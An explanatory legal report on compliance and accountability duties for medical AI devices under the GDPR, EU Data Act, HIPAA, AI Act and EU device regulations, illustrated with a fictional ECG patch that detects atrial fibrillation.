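# Accountability duties for medical AI products under the GDPR, the EU Data Act, HIPAA and the EU AI Act

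## Four laws and the medical AI products they cover

A medical AI product is software that uses artificial intelligence to diagnose disease, predict it or guide its treatment. It may run on its own, such as a program that reads chest X-rays, or inside a device such as a heart monitor. Several laws apply before the product reaches a patient and while doctors use it. In the European Union these are mainly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Data Act and the AI Act, alongside the EU's regulations on medical devices. In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) protects patient data in most of the health-care system, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a device. Legislators wrote these laws at different times and for different purposes, and each applies under different conditions. All of them can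 therefore apply to one product when most do not apply to a similar product sold through another channel.

A fictional product illustrates the differences. A German company makes an adhesive chest patch that patients wear for two weeks. The patch records the heart's electrical activity as an electrocardiogram (ECG), and its software flags atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. The company trained the software on ECGs from German and American patients and sells the patch to hospitals in both countries.

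### What each law regulates

The GDPR, which has applied since 25 May 2018, regulates personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable living person. It treats health data as a special category and forbids their use unless a listed exception applies. It binds organisations established in the EU, wherever their patients live, and organisations elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. The German maker of the ECG patch must therefore follow the GDPR for its American recordings as well as its German ones, as long as someone could reasonably trace them to a person. National data protection authorities enforce the regulation, and the European Data Protection Board coordinates their work across countries. Germany has a federal authority and state authorities.

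The Data Act covers the personal and non-personal data that connected products generate. A connected product is, roughly, an object that collects data about its use or surroundings and can transmit them, such as a car, a tractor or an insulin pump. The Act gives the product's owner or renter a right to the data and limits how the manufacturer can use them. Most of the Act has applied since 12 September 2025, and it covers products on the EU market wherever the manufacturer is based. Each member state names the authorities that enforce it, but data protection authorities remain responsible for personal data, and the GDPR prevails if the two regulations conflict. A hospital in Munich that buys the ECG patch therefore has rights under the Data Act that a hospital in Ohio buying the same patch lacks.

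HIPAA, a US federal statute of 1996, applies only to data held by certain organizations. Its Privacy, Security and Breach Notification Rules bind health plans, clearinghouses that process medical claims, care providers that bill electronically, and the firms that handle patient data for them. An ECG in the Ohio hospital's records is protected health information, but the same trace in an app that a patient bought online usually is not. The Office for Civil Rights in the US Department of Health and Human Services enforces the rules, and state attorneys general can also sue. HIPAA does not cover whether software diagnoses correctly, which is a matter for the FDA.

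The AI Act regulates AI systems, largely as products. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview of the law, sorts systems into four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or none. The Act bans practices that pose an unacceptable risk and places most of its duties on high-risk systems, which the Commission says include AI in robot-assisted surgery. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the current text, the Act covers companies anywhere in the world that place AI systems on the EU market, organisations in the EU that use them, and parties abroad if the system's output is used in the EU. It does not cover research and development before a product goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. National market surveillance authorities enforce the Act,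 and for medical devices these are the authorities that already supervise devices.

A product covered by several of these laws must meet the requirements of each. Article 2(7) of the AI Act leaves the GDPR unchanged except for two narrow provisions, one on detecting and correcting bias and one on supervised test environments. A maker that meets the AI Act's rules on training data may still have obtained the data unlawfully, and a hospital that complies fully with HIPAA may still be using software that misses many arrhythmias.

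### Accountability as a duty to show compliance

Article 5(2) of the GDPR gives accountability its clearest legal meaning. It makes the controller, the party that decides why and how to use personal data, responsible for following the data protection principles and requires it to be able to demonstrate that it does. The duty to demonstrate matters most in a dispute, because it puts the burden of proof on the controller. In 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled on a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency that had exposed data on more than six million people (C-340/21). The Court held that the agency, not the people suing it, had to prove that its security measures were appropriate.

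In another case that year (C-60/22), an asylum applicant in Germany argued that an authority had used their file unlawfully because it lacked the records and agreements that the GDPR requires. The Court held that missing paperwork of this kind breaches the GDPR but does not by itself make the use of the data unlawful or entitle the person to have the data erased. Accountability is also distinct from liability, the duty to pay for harm, because a maker with complete records can still injure a patient.

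HIPAA's full title includes the word "accountability", but the law has no general principle like Article 5(2) of the GDPR. Some of its specific rules impose similar duties. Hospitals and their contractors must put policies in writing and keep the documents for six years. After a suspected data breach, the organisation has the burden of showing that it gave every notice the law requires, or that no breach took place. The Data Act's duties are narrower still. A manufacturer that refuses to hand over data because they contain trade secrets must justify the refusal in writing and report it to the authority, but no article requires it to prove that it complies with the Act as a whole.

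Under device law and the AI Act, makers must provide much of the proof of compliance before they sell a product. The AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to complete a conformity assessment, the process of demonstrating whether the system meets the Act's requirements, before placing it on the market. The EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, a committee of national authorities, addresses accountability directly in questions and answers issued jointly with the Artificial Intelligence Board (MDCG, 2025). It derives accountability from documentation and transparency. The maker describes how the software turns inputs into outputs, so the hospital can understand a result and both can explain a decision afterwards. This idea of accountability is narrower than the GDPR's. It concerns the ability to explain, and the answer leaves open who bears the burden of proof when an explanation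 is missing.

The maker of the ECG patch and its customers must therefore prove different things to different reviewers, and no single authority sees all the evidence. A German data protection authority can ask the maker why it was allowed to train on the recordings. An independent assessor reviews the clinical evidence before the patch is first sold in Europe. The Office for Civil Rights can ask the Ohio hospital how it secured the traces.

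### Device law: purpose, risk class and CE marking

Much of the AI Act's effect on medicine depends on two older regulations, the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) and the IVDR, which covers laboratory tests. Both start from a product's intended purpose, which is the use the manufacturer states on the label and in the instructions, advertising and clinical evaluation. Regardless of how its code works, software is a medical device if its stated use is medical, such as the diagnosis, prevention, monitoring, prediction, prognosis or treatment of disease. The MDR applies to the ECG patch if its brochure mentions atrial fibrillation, but it would probably not apply if the maker sold the same hardware to joggers as a pulse counter and made no claim about disease.

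The MDR sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, in rising order of risk, and the IVDR uses classes A to D. Rule 11 in Annex VIII of the MDR sets the class of software. Software that supplies information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is in class IIa. It rises to class IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to class III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Software that monitors bodily processes is also in class IIa, or in IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger. All other software is in class I. Under the directive that preceded the MDR, manufacturers could put much stand-alone software in the lowest class and certify it themselves, so Rule 11 subjected many programs to outside scrutiny for the first time.

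The patch's software informs a diagnosis, so it must be at least class IIa. A missed arrhythmia leaves a patient untreated and at greater risk of stroke, so an assessor could well require a higher class. The fictional maker chooses class IIb.

For devices in class IIa or higher, the manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority designates and supervises. The notified body audits the manufacturer's quality management system and examines technical documentation before issuing the certificate. The manufacturer then signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking, which allows sale throughout the EU. No government agency approves the device, whereas in the United States the FDA decides whether such products can be sold.

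A notified body may also certify a product without having reviewed that product's own documentation. According to the MDCG, notified bodies may continue to review documentation by sampling when they also check the AI Act's requirements. They examine at least one representative device from each generic group for class IIb, and from each broader category for class IIa. If the maker of the patch sells several similar monitors, the notified body may have reviewed the documentation of one of the others.

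### How a medical device becomes a high-risk AI system

Article 6(1) of the AI Act makes the device classes decisive for AI as well. An AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must itself be a product under one of the EU product laws listed in Annex I, which include the MDR and IVDR, or serve as a safety component of such a product. And that product must need a conformity assessment by a third party, which for medical devices means a notified body. The MDCG worked out the results for each type of device, in a list that it calls non-exhaustive:

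| Type of device | Notified body involved? | High-risk under Article 6(1)? |
|---|---|---|
| MDR class I, ordinary | No | No |
| MDR class I, if sterile, measuring or a reusable surgical instrument | Yes | Yes |
| MDR classes IIa, IIb and III | Yes | Yes |
| MDR Annex XVI (products without a medical purpose, such as coloured contact lenses) | Yes | Yes |
| IVDR class A, not sterile | No | No |
| IVDR class A, sterile | Yes | Yes |
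| IVDR classes B, C and D | Yes | Yes |
| Devices that a hospital makes for its own use under Article 5(5) of the MDR or IVDR | No | No |

The ECG patch is high-risk under the AI Act because it is in class IIb, and it would also be high-risk in class IIa. The law firm Taylor Wessing expects the vast majority of AI-enabled devices to be high-risk, because Rule 11 and its counterparts require a notified body to assess them. The MDCG points out that a device's MDR class determines whether it is high-risk under the AI Act, but that being high-risk does not raise its MDR class. A maker that can defend a class I classification therefore avoids both the notified body and the AI Act's heaviest duties.

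Some results of the MDCG's reading look odd. For a class I device with a measuring function, the notified body checks only the aspects that concern measurement and would have no reason to look at the AI, yet its involvement is enough to make the AI high-risk. An arrhythmia detector that a hospital builds for itself falls outside Article 6(1), however dangerous an error would be. The guidance is not binding, and only the Court of Justice can give a final interpretation.

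The guidance also dates from June 2025, and the AI Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), has since narrowed one of the terms it relies on, "safety component". Under the amended Article 6, AI is not a safety component if it serves only user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control and has no bearing on safety. It remains one if its failure would endanger health. If the patch had a second AI feature that planned the postal return of used patches, that feature would no longer be high-risk, even though the device is in class IIb. A feature that saved battery power would be harder to classify, since a fault could stop the two-week recording halfway through. The change does not exempt the atrial fibrillation software, because it is either a device in its own right or a component whose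 failure can hurt someone.

AI systems can also qualify as high-risk under Article 6(2), through the list of sensitive uses in Annex III. A few of these uses involve health care: triage of emergency patients, decisions on who may receive public health services, and the pricing of health insurance. A triage program that is also a medical device can fall under both this route and the product-law route. The MDCG holds that the product-law route alone should govern in that case, and the AI Omnibus confirms this for the choice of assessment procedure. Neither expressly settles which of the two starting dates applies to such a program.

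Taylor Wessing reports that industry associations, including MedTech Europe and Germany's BVMed, lobbied for the AI requirements to apply to medical devices through device law alone. The European Parliament proposed moving the MDR and IVDR to Section B of Annex I, where the AI Act applies only in small part. The final compromise moved machinery to Section B but not medical devices. The MDCG gives a substantive reason for keeping both sets of rules, which is that the MDR and IVDR deal with the risks of software but do not expressly address those specific to AI. The industry's complaint about double work is also partly justified, since both regimes require risk management, quality management and technical documentation.

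Two provisions reduce the overlap between the AI Act and device law. Makers may include the AI Act's documentation in the files they already keep under device law. A new Article 2(13) also lets the Commission limit some AI Act duties where device law protects people equally well, provided that overall protection does not fall. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases, and until it does, makers have to plan for both regimes in full.

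### What applies now and what comes later

The AI Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the high-risk duties would have begun. It delayed the duties for devices by one year, from August 2027 to August 2028, and those for the listed uses by sixteen months, from August 2026 to December 2027. The European Parliament and Council justified the delay by citing late technical standards and member states that had not yet set up the necessary authorities.

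The table shows the legal position as of December 2026. Its earlier AI Act dates follow the amended Article 113, which Eduverse reproduces in *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

| Date | Law | What applies from then | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 to 2009 | HIPAA | Privacy Rule (2003), Security Rule (2005), Breach Notification Rule (2009) | Binding |
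| 25 May 2018 | GDPR | All duties | Binding |
| 26 May 2021 | MDR | Device duties, with transition periods for older devices (IVDR: 26 May 2022) | Binding |
| 2 February 2025 | AI Act | First eight bans; AI literacy of staff | Binding; literacy duty softened in July 2026 |
| 2 August 2025 | AI Act | Duties for general-purpose AI models; rules on notified bodies | Binding |
| 12 September 2025 | Data Act | Most duties, including access to product data | Binding |
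| 2 August 2026 | AI Act | General start, including most transparency duties | Binding |
| 12 September 2026 | Data Act | Duty to design new connected products for data access | Binding |
| 2 December 2026 | AI Act | Ban on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child abuse material; marking of synthetic content by older systems | Binding |
| 2 August 2027 | AI Act | Deadline for the Commission to specify which overlapping duties it will limit | Future |
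| 2 December 2027 | AI Act | High-risk duties for listed uses (Annex III) | Future |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act | High-risk duties for medical devices and other products (Annex I) | Future |
| 2 August 2030 | AI Act | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | Future |

Article 6 is among the postponed provisions, so strictly speaking no medical device is a high-risk AI system yet, and makers who apply the classification today are preparing for a later duty. They also depend on their notified bodies being ready. Notified bodies that already assess devices may, under certain conditions, assess high-risk AI without a separate designation under the AI Act for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the device duties begin. A maker that wants a valid assessment by August 2028 has good reason to ask its notified body now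 whether it has applied for designation under the AI Act.

More changes are under discussion, but none is law. The law firm White & Case noted in its client alert *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* that the Commission's November 2025 proposals to amend the GDPR and the Data Act were still in negotiation after the AI provisions had passed separately. A pending reform of the MDR and IVDR would cut back the AI Act's role for devices. Parliament's health committee has largely kept the Commission's draft of that reform, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*.

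In December 2026, therefore, the company that makes the ECG patch and the Munich hospital that uses it have very few duties under the AI Act. None of the bans concerns them, and the patch doesn't converse with patients or generate images. Article 4 still requires both to take measures to support the AI literacy of staff who work with the system, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The company could start selling the patch in Munich now with a CE marking under the MDR alone, and devices on the market before August 2028 stay largely exempt unless their design changes significantly.

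## Identifying who is responsible for the data and the model

The maker of the ECG patch and the hospitals that buy it need to know their roles before they can work out their duties, and each law assigns roles based on different facts. Roles under the GDPR depend on who makes the decisions about personal data. Under HIPAA, they depend on what kind of organisation holds the data and who it works for. Under the AI Act, they depend on whose name is on the system and who uses it, and under the Data Act, on who owns the product and who controls its data. In the example, the patch sends each recording to the maker's servers, where the software analyses it and returns a report to the hospital. A different technical set-up could change several of the roles.

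### Controllers and processors under the GDPR

Article 4 of the GDPR defines the controller as the party that determines, alone or with others, the purposes and means of processing personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) gives the main guidance on this test in its *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor* (2021). The controller decides why the data are processed and chooses the "essential means": which data to use, about whom, for how long, and who may see them. A processor may choose practical details such as the software or the exact security measures. A controller does not need access to the data, so a company that orders a study and receives only statistics can still be the controller if it decided what the researchers should collect and why.

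A processor is a separate organisation that handles personal data on the controller's behalf, so a hospital's radiology department cannot be the processor for its cardiology department. An IT firm is a processor if its support work inevitably gives it regular access to personal data, but the EDPB does not count a specialist who fixes one bug and might accidentally see a record. If the patch's software ran on the Munich hospital's own computers and the maker never received a recording, the maker might have no GDPR role in the hospital's use of the software.

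Under Article 26 of the GDPR, parties that together determine the purposes and means of processing are joint controllers. They may make one common decision, or separate decisions that complement each other and are necessary for the processing. In an EDPB example, the developer of a blood pressure app, a supplier of apps for doctors and a hospital want to find out whether changes in blood pressure help predict certain diseases. They are joint controllers for the study because they chose its purpose together and all accepted the essential means. If the supplier had only run the analysis for the other two, with no purpose of its own, it would be a processor.

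In clinical trials, an investigator who drafts the protocol with the sponsor may be a joint controller, while one who accepts a protocol written by the sponsor is a processor. In both cases, the hospital remains the controller of the same data in the patient's medical file.

The GDPR assigns roles by operation, so one company can hold several. A vendor whose product reads a hospital's scans is a processor when it produces the readings. If it keeps the scans to train its next model for its own purposes, it becomes the controller for that training. Doing so against the hospital's instructions is also an infringement under Article 28(10). Even with the hospital's agreement, the vendor needs its own lawful basis for the training.

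Sending the recordings to the maker, the step between reading and training, is harder to classify. In Fashion ID (C-40/17), the EU Court of Justice held that a retailer with Facebook's "Like" button on its website was a joint controller with Facebook for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did with the data later. By the same reasoning, a hospital that knowingly adopts a patch built to send recordings to the maker for training could share responsibility for the sending but not for the training.

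### Roles under HIPAA and the Data Act

The Ohio hospital is a covered entity under HIPAA because it provides care and bills electronically. A business associate is an outside party that creates, receives, maintains or transmits protected health information to perform a service for a covered entity. Any of its subcontractors that handle the data, such as a cloud host, are also business associates. A company that meets the definition is a business associate even without a signed contract.

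The patch's maker is a business associate of the Ohio hospital because it receives identifiable recordings and analyses them for the hospital. The maker would have no HIPAA role if it only sold the patches and received no patient data. If it instead read the recordings as a diagnostic testing facility and billed insurers itself, it would be a care provider and a covered entity. The hospital could then send it recordings for a patient's treatment without a business associate agreement.

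HIPAA has no equivalent of the GDPR rule that turns a processor into a controller. A business associate that wants to train its own model on a hospital's data remains a business associate, and it may use the data this way only if HIPAA and its agreement permit it.

Under the Data Act, the user is the person or organisation that owns a connected product, has a contractual right to use it temporarily, or receives a related service. The Munich hospital is the user of the patches it buys. The data describe the patient who wears a patch for two weeks, but the patient is a user only if they meet one of those conditions.

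Under the Data Act, the data holder is the party with the right or duty to use the product's data and make them available. This is often the manufacturer. A recital of the Act states that a GDPR processor does not act as a data holder. The manufacturer is therefore probably not the data holder for ECGs it analyses solely on the Munich hospital's instructions, but it is the data holder for the battery and fault data it collects for itself.

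### Providers, deployers and product manufacturers under the AI Act

The provider is the party that develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name or brand, even if it charges nothing. A deployer, such as the Munich hospital, uses the system under its own authority. Personal, non-professional use is excluded, so a patient who looks up their own result is not a deployer.

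Article 25(3) adds that when AI is a safety component of another product, the product's manufacturer counts as the AI's provider if it sells the AI with the product under its own name or later puts it into service under that name. For example, if a start-up wrote a component that shuts the patch down before it overheats, and the patch's maker sold that component inside the patch under its own brand, the maker would be the component's provider and the start-up would be a supplier.

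The table sets out the roles for the ECG patch at each stage.

| Stage | GDPR | HIPAA | AI Act | Data Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First training | Maker is controller | Ohio hospital is covered entity; maker's role depends on how it got the recordings | Maker is not yet a provider | None through the patch |
| Sale | None from the sale alone | None from the sale alone | Maker is provider in the EU | Munich hospital becomes user |
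| Use in Munich | Hospital is controller; maker is processor | None | Hospital is deployer; maker is provider | Hospital is user; maker is data holder for data it collects for itself |
| Use in Ohio | Maker has a processor's duties; hospital has none | Hospital is covered entity; maker is business associate | None, if the output stays in the US | None |
| Maker retrains on hospitals' recordings | Maker is controller | Maker is still business associate for Ohio's data | Maker is still provider | Maker needs a contract with the user to use non-personal data |
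| Munich hospital retrains the software | Hospital is controller | None | Hospital may become provider | Hospital is still user |

Because of these mismatches, a compliance officer who knows that the maker is the provider under the AI Act cannot infer who must answer a patient's request for their data. While the product is in use in Munich, the hospital must answer, even though the maker stores the recordings. Once the maker has copied the recordings for training, the patient can also make requests to the maker about the copies, for as long as they remain personal data.

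### When a hospital or integrator becomes the provider

Article 25(1) of the AI Act, reproduced as amended by Osborne Clarke, transfers the provider's duties to a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party that rebrands a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives another system a purpose that makes it high-risk. The article will matter for medical devices from August 2028, and the Commission may limit it. Article 16 of the MDR already contains a similar rule for device manufacturers, so a hospital that alters the patch today can take on duties under device law.

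A hospital chain that puts its own name on the patch's software becomes the provider even if it doesn't change the code. The AI Act allows contracts to allocate the obligations differently, so the chain could agree with the original maker that the maker will keep doing the compliance work. The MDR is more specific about when a distributor or importer that sells a device under its own name avoids the manufacturer's duties. It does so only if the label identifies the original manufacturer and that manufacturer has agreed to remain responsible.

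A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first conformity assessment. It must also affect compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alter the purpose for which the system was assessed. Changes that the provider planned and documented in advance do not count, even in software that keeps learning during use. King & Spalding's *Navigating the Interplay Between EU AI Act and Medical Device Regulations* (2025), a law firm's summary of the MDCG's guidance, adds that a substantial modification requires a new assessment even if the system stays with its current deployer, so the rule also applies when a hospital keeps the altered version for its own use.

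If the Munich hospital retrains the atrial fibrillation software on its own patients in a way the maker had not planned for, the software's accuracy may change for some groups, and the hospital would probably become the provider. The hospital's role is less clear if it only lowers the alarm threshold in a settings menu. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, discusses a similar case in which an employer adjusts the scoring weights of recruitment software through the vendor's interface. The level of risk may shift even though no code or training data have changed. Schnurr takes a rule of thumb from the Commission's guide to EU product rules that a change is substantial if the first risk assessment no longer covers the product, or if the change adds a hazard or makes harm more likely or more serious, so that the product needs further safeguards.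 Under that test, the hospital could choose any threshold within the range the maker had assessed without making a substantial change.

A hospital might also argue that the modification rule does not apply because its retrained version is an in-house device. The rule covers only altered systems that remain high-risk, and in-house devices are not high-risk. A recital of the MDR gives the argument some support, as it mentions modifying devices in-house as well as making them. But the hospital would have to show that no equivalent device on the market meets its patients' needs, which may be difficult while the original patch is on sale.

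A party that gives a system a new intended purpose becomes its provider if that purpose makes the system high-risk when it was not before. This applies to a clinic that adapts a joggers' pulse counter to detect atrial fibrillation. It also applies to a company that builds ECG-reading software on a general-purpose chatbot and sells it for diagnosis, even if the company leaves the underlying model unchanged. If the system was already high-risk, a new purpose, such as extending the ECG patch from adults to children, falls under the rule on substantial modification instead.

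Everyday use of general assistants is harder to classify. Schnurr describes personnel staff who rank job applicants by hand but use a company-wide assistant to summarise CVs, and warns that a low threshold for becoming a provider would turn many ordinary users into providers. A cardiologist who asks such an assistant to summarise a patient's earlier ECG reports is in a similar position. The Act defines the intended purpose by the provider's instructions, advertising and documentation, and one doctor's improvised use doesn't change these. A hospital that instructed its staff in a written protocol to sort ECGs by urgency with the assistant would have a weaker argument that it is not a provider.

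Risk can change without anyone's role changing. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital links four AI systems from different vendors. One scores patients' risk before surgery, and others use the score to advise on anaesthetic doses and set alarm thresholds on the ward. The vendor of the risk score recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance, so the update is probably not a substantial modification. The anaesthesia and alarm systems now receive scores in a different range from the one their makers used to validate them, and may perform worse even though nobody has changed them. Article 25 of the AI Act does not make anyone the provider of the combination, unless the hospital modified the systems by linking them.

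### What the original provider and its suppliers must hand over

When Article 25(1) transfers the role, the original provider stops being the provider of that specific system but must cooperate closely with its successor. In the AI Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council specified what this includes where relevant:

- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance with the provider's duties
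- information about known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

If the Munich hospital became the provider of a retrained version, the patch's maker would have to warn it, for instance, that the software tends to mistake frequent extra heartbeats for atrial fibrillation. The maker could still protect its trade secrets. Schnurr, who wrote before the final text was available, called for guidance on how this protection interacts with the duty to cooperate. The new list does not settle that question.

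The duty to cooperate does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. This exception can help the maker of a pulse counter or a general chatbot, but it is of little use to the maker of the ECG patch, because the patch is high-risk from the start.

Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service may not keep a general system out of the high-risk category. According to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, such an exclusion does not count under the Commission's draft if the provider's own examples or marketing promote high-risk uses. The original provider may also not learn that another party has taken over its role. Schnurr finds no direct duty in the Act for a third party to tell the original provider about a modification.

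Suppliers have a separate duty under Article 25(4). Suppose the maker of the patch adds a feature that uses another company's general-purpose language model to turn each recording into a written report. The two companies must specify in a written agreement the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance the maker needs to comply fully with the Act. This could include data on the model's typical errors, advance notice of a new version, and time to test it before it replaces the old one. *Recital 88*, from the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the Act's explanatory text, shows that the duty also covers firms that train, retrain or test models for a provider.

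The AI Omnibus added "AI model" to the list of supplies that require such an agreement. Bertuzzi (2026) had reported in March, in *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties*, that parliamentary officials wanted to include providers of general-purpose models. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even if they publish their models under an open licence. It is hard to see how a company that offers a model for anonymous download could sign an agreement with every medical firm that builds on it.

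Schnurr also notes that Article 25(4) does not include the exception for providers that rule out high-risk changes. A chatbot company that forbids medical use might owe nothing to a firm that turns its chatbot into a diagnostic tool, but owe assistance to one that builds the chatbot into a larger diagnostic system. DATUREX's *Recital 85*, another copy of the explanatory text, points towards cooperation in both cases "unless provided otherwise", which leaves the conflict unresolved.

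### The documents that record responsibility

Article 28 of the GDPR requires a written contract between controller and processor. It must describe the subject matter, duration, nature and purpose of the processing, the types of data and the groups of people concerned. It must also bind the processor to:

- act only on documented instructions
- keep the data confidential and secure
- obtain authorisation before engaging another processor
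- help with patients' requests, data breaches and impact assessments
- delete or return the data at the end, as the controller chooses
- provide evidence of compliance and allow audits

The EDPB expects the contract to set specific terms rather than copy the article. For the patch, "health data" would be too vague a description, but "two-week ECG recordings of cardiology patients" would be specific enough. Without a contract, both parties infringe the GDPR, and the processor still counts as a processor.

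Joint controllers need an arrangement that divides their duties, in particular who informs patients and who answers their requests. The GDPR prescribes no form for it, but the EDPB recommends a binding document. The parties must make the essence of the arrangement available to patients, who may exercise their rights against any of them regardless of its terms.

Records kept under Article 30 of the GDPR show an inspector what each organisation does with personal data. The controller lists its purposes, the categories of people and data, the recipients, any transfers abroad and, where possible, the deletion periods and security measures. A processor keeps a shorter record for each controller it serves. The patch's maker needs both kinds because it is a controller when it trains its own model and a processor when it works for hospitals. Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems who use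 sensitive data to detect and correct bias must also state in these records why this was strictly necessary and why other data would not have been enough. The AI Omnibus kept this condition and extended it to deployers and to providers of other AI systems and models. HIPAA requires no comparable register.

Under HIPAA, the Ohio hospital must have a business associate agreement before it gives the maker identifiable recordings. The agreement states the permitted uses and requires the maker to safeguard the data, report breaches, bind its subcontractors to the same restrictions and, where feasible, return or destroy the data when the agreement ends. With narrow exceptions, it cannot permit uses that HIPAA forbids the hospital. In 2016 an orthopaedic clinic in North Carolina paid $750,000 to settle a case over giving a vendor the X-rays of about 17,300 patients without such an agreement.

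### Whether contracts shift responsibility to the weaker party

A small hospital rarely negotiates with a large vendor on equal terms. It often signs the vendor's standard contract, which may describe the vendor as only a processor and leave the hospital responsible for everything else. In their consultation response, *Comments on EDPB Guidelines 07/2020*, McAuley, Edwards and colleagues (2020) asked the EDPB to clarify how far technology providers influence the purposes and means of processing, especially where there is a clear imbalance of power.

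The final guidelines protect the hospital in one respect, because they treat a vendor that decides why and how to use the data as a controller even if the contract calls it a processor. Data protection authorities can act on that basis. Similarly, under HIPAA, a company cannot avoid being a business associate by refusing to sign an agreement.

Under the EDPB guidelines, weak bargaining power does not excuse a small customer for agreeing to unlawful terms, and a controller that freely accepts a service takes on full responsibility for complying with the GDPR. The board suggests using official standard clauses to rebalance negotiations, but vendors do not have to use them. The Data Act gives firmer protection against unfair terms about data access, data use or related liability, which do not bind a business if another business imposed them. None of these rules generally prevents a vendor from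 using its contract to make a hospital bear the cost of a failure.

Under the AI Act, a vendor can shift work to its customers without a contract term. Schnurr observes that providers choose how broadly to define the scope of the first conformity assessment, and that this choice determines who bears the burden of later reassessments. If the maker of the patch has it assessed only for adults without pacemakers, the maker avoids some testing, but a hospital that adapts the patch for other patients may then become the provider and have to supply the missing evidence. Before buying, the Munich hospital should therefore check whether the stated purpose covers its patients and whether the maker has planned for the updates the hospital will need.

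## Obtaining European patient data to train a model

Suppose the maker of the ECG patch, before it had a product to sell, asked the Munich hospital for 50,000 archived ECGs to train its software, each with a cardiologist's diagnosis. The AI Act does not cover this stage, but the GDPR applies from the first recording. The hospital and the maker must decide whether the recordings are personal data, which legal ground and which exception for health data allow their use, whether training is compatible with the original purpose, and which safeguards to apply. Each should record its reasoning, because it may have to demonstrate compliance under Article 5(2) of the GDPR.

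### Deciding whether the recordings are personal data

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data. Under recital 26, data are anonymous if nobody can identify the person by means reasonably likely to be used, given the cost, the time and the available technology. Deleting names rarely makes data anonymous, because an exact date, an age and a rare diagnosis can together identify one patient. Hospitals more often pseudonymise data by replacing the name with a code and keeping the key that links the two. The coded recordings remain personal data for the Munich hospital, which has the key. Lawyers long disagreed about whether they are also personal data for a company that receives them without the key.

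The EU Court of Justice addressed this in EDPS v SRB (C-413/23 P). According to the Court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the dispute followed the resolution of a Spanish bank in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on possible compensation. It sent some of the comments, in pseudonymised form, to the consultancy Deloitte. Several people complained that the SRB had not told them about the transfer. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees EU bodies, agreed with them, but the EU's General Court annulled the EDPS's decision.

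The Court of Justice set that judgment aside and sent the case back. It held that pseudonymised data may not be personal data for a recipient if the coding effectively prevents that recipient from identifying anyone. The duty to inform people, however, arises when the controller collects the data and depends on whether the controller can identify them. The Board therefore had to tell people about the transfer even if the comments were not personal data for Deloitte. The case concerned the data protection regulation for EU institutions, but the law firm Baker Botts points out in *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* that the regulation's definitions match those of the GDPR.

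Under the ruling, the maker may be outside the GDPR for the archived ECGs if the hospital keeps the key and the maker has no other realistic way to identify patients. The hospital still needs a legal ground for sending the recordings and has to inform patients about the recipient. The maker has a weaker argument for recordings from patches already in use, because it stores those on the hospital's behalf together with the patients' identities and could probably match a coded copy to the original.

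### Finding a ground in Article 6 and an exception in Article 9

If the recordings are personal data for the maker, the maker needs both one of the six legal grounds in Article 6 of the GDPR and one of the ten exceptions in Article 9 to the ban on using health data. The Court of Justice confirmed in 2023 (C-667/21) that both are required. Three combinations of ground and exception are realistic for training.

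| Article 6 ground | Article 9 exception | Use for the ECG recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Explicit consent | Possible, but the hospital must reach each patient, and patients may withdraw |
| Task in the public interest | Scientific research or public health, based on a statute | Suits a university hospital with a legal research mandate; rarely suits a company |
| Legitimate interests | Scientific research, based on a statute | The maker's most likely route without consent |

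A public hospital cannot rely on legitimate interests for its public tasks, so the hospital and the AI maker may need different legal bases for the same transfer.

The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), requested by the Irish data protection authority, explains how to test legitimate interests for AI. First, the interest must be lawful, precisely stated and real. "Detecting atrial fibrillation in two-week recordings" would probably pass, but "future AI products" would be too vague. Second, the processing must be necessary, so the maker has to consider whether fewer recordings or less intrusive data would be enough. Third, patients' interests and rights must not override the maker's interest. This depends on the sensitivity of the data, the possible consequences and what patients could reasonably expect. Someone who had an ECG after fainting may not expect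 a device company to receive it. The maker can improve the balance with extra safeguards, such as an unconditional right to object, but measures the GDPR already requires do not count.

Passing this test satisfies only Article 6, and Article 9 contains no exception for legitimate interests. The law firm A&O Shearman notes in *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* that the EDPB excluded special categories of data and the compatibility of purposes from its opinion. These are two of the hardest questions for medical AI.

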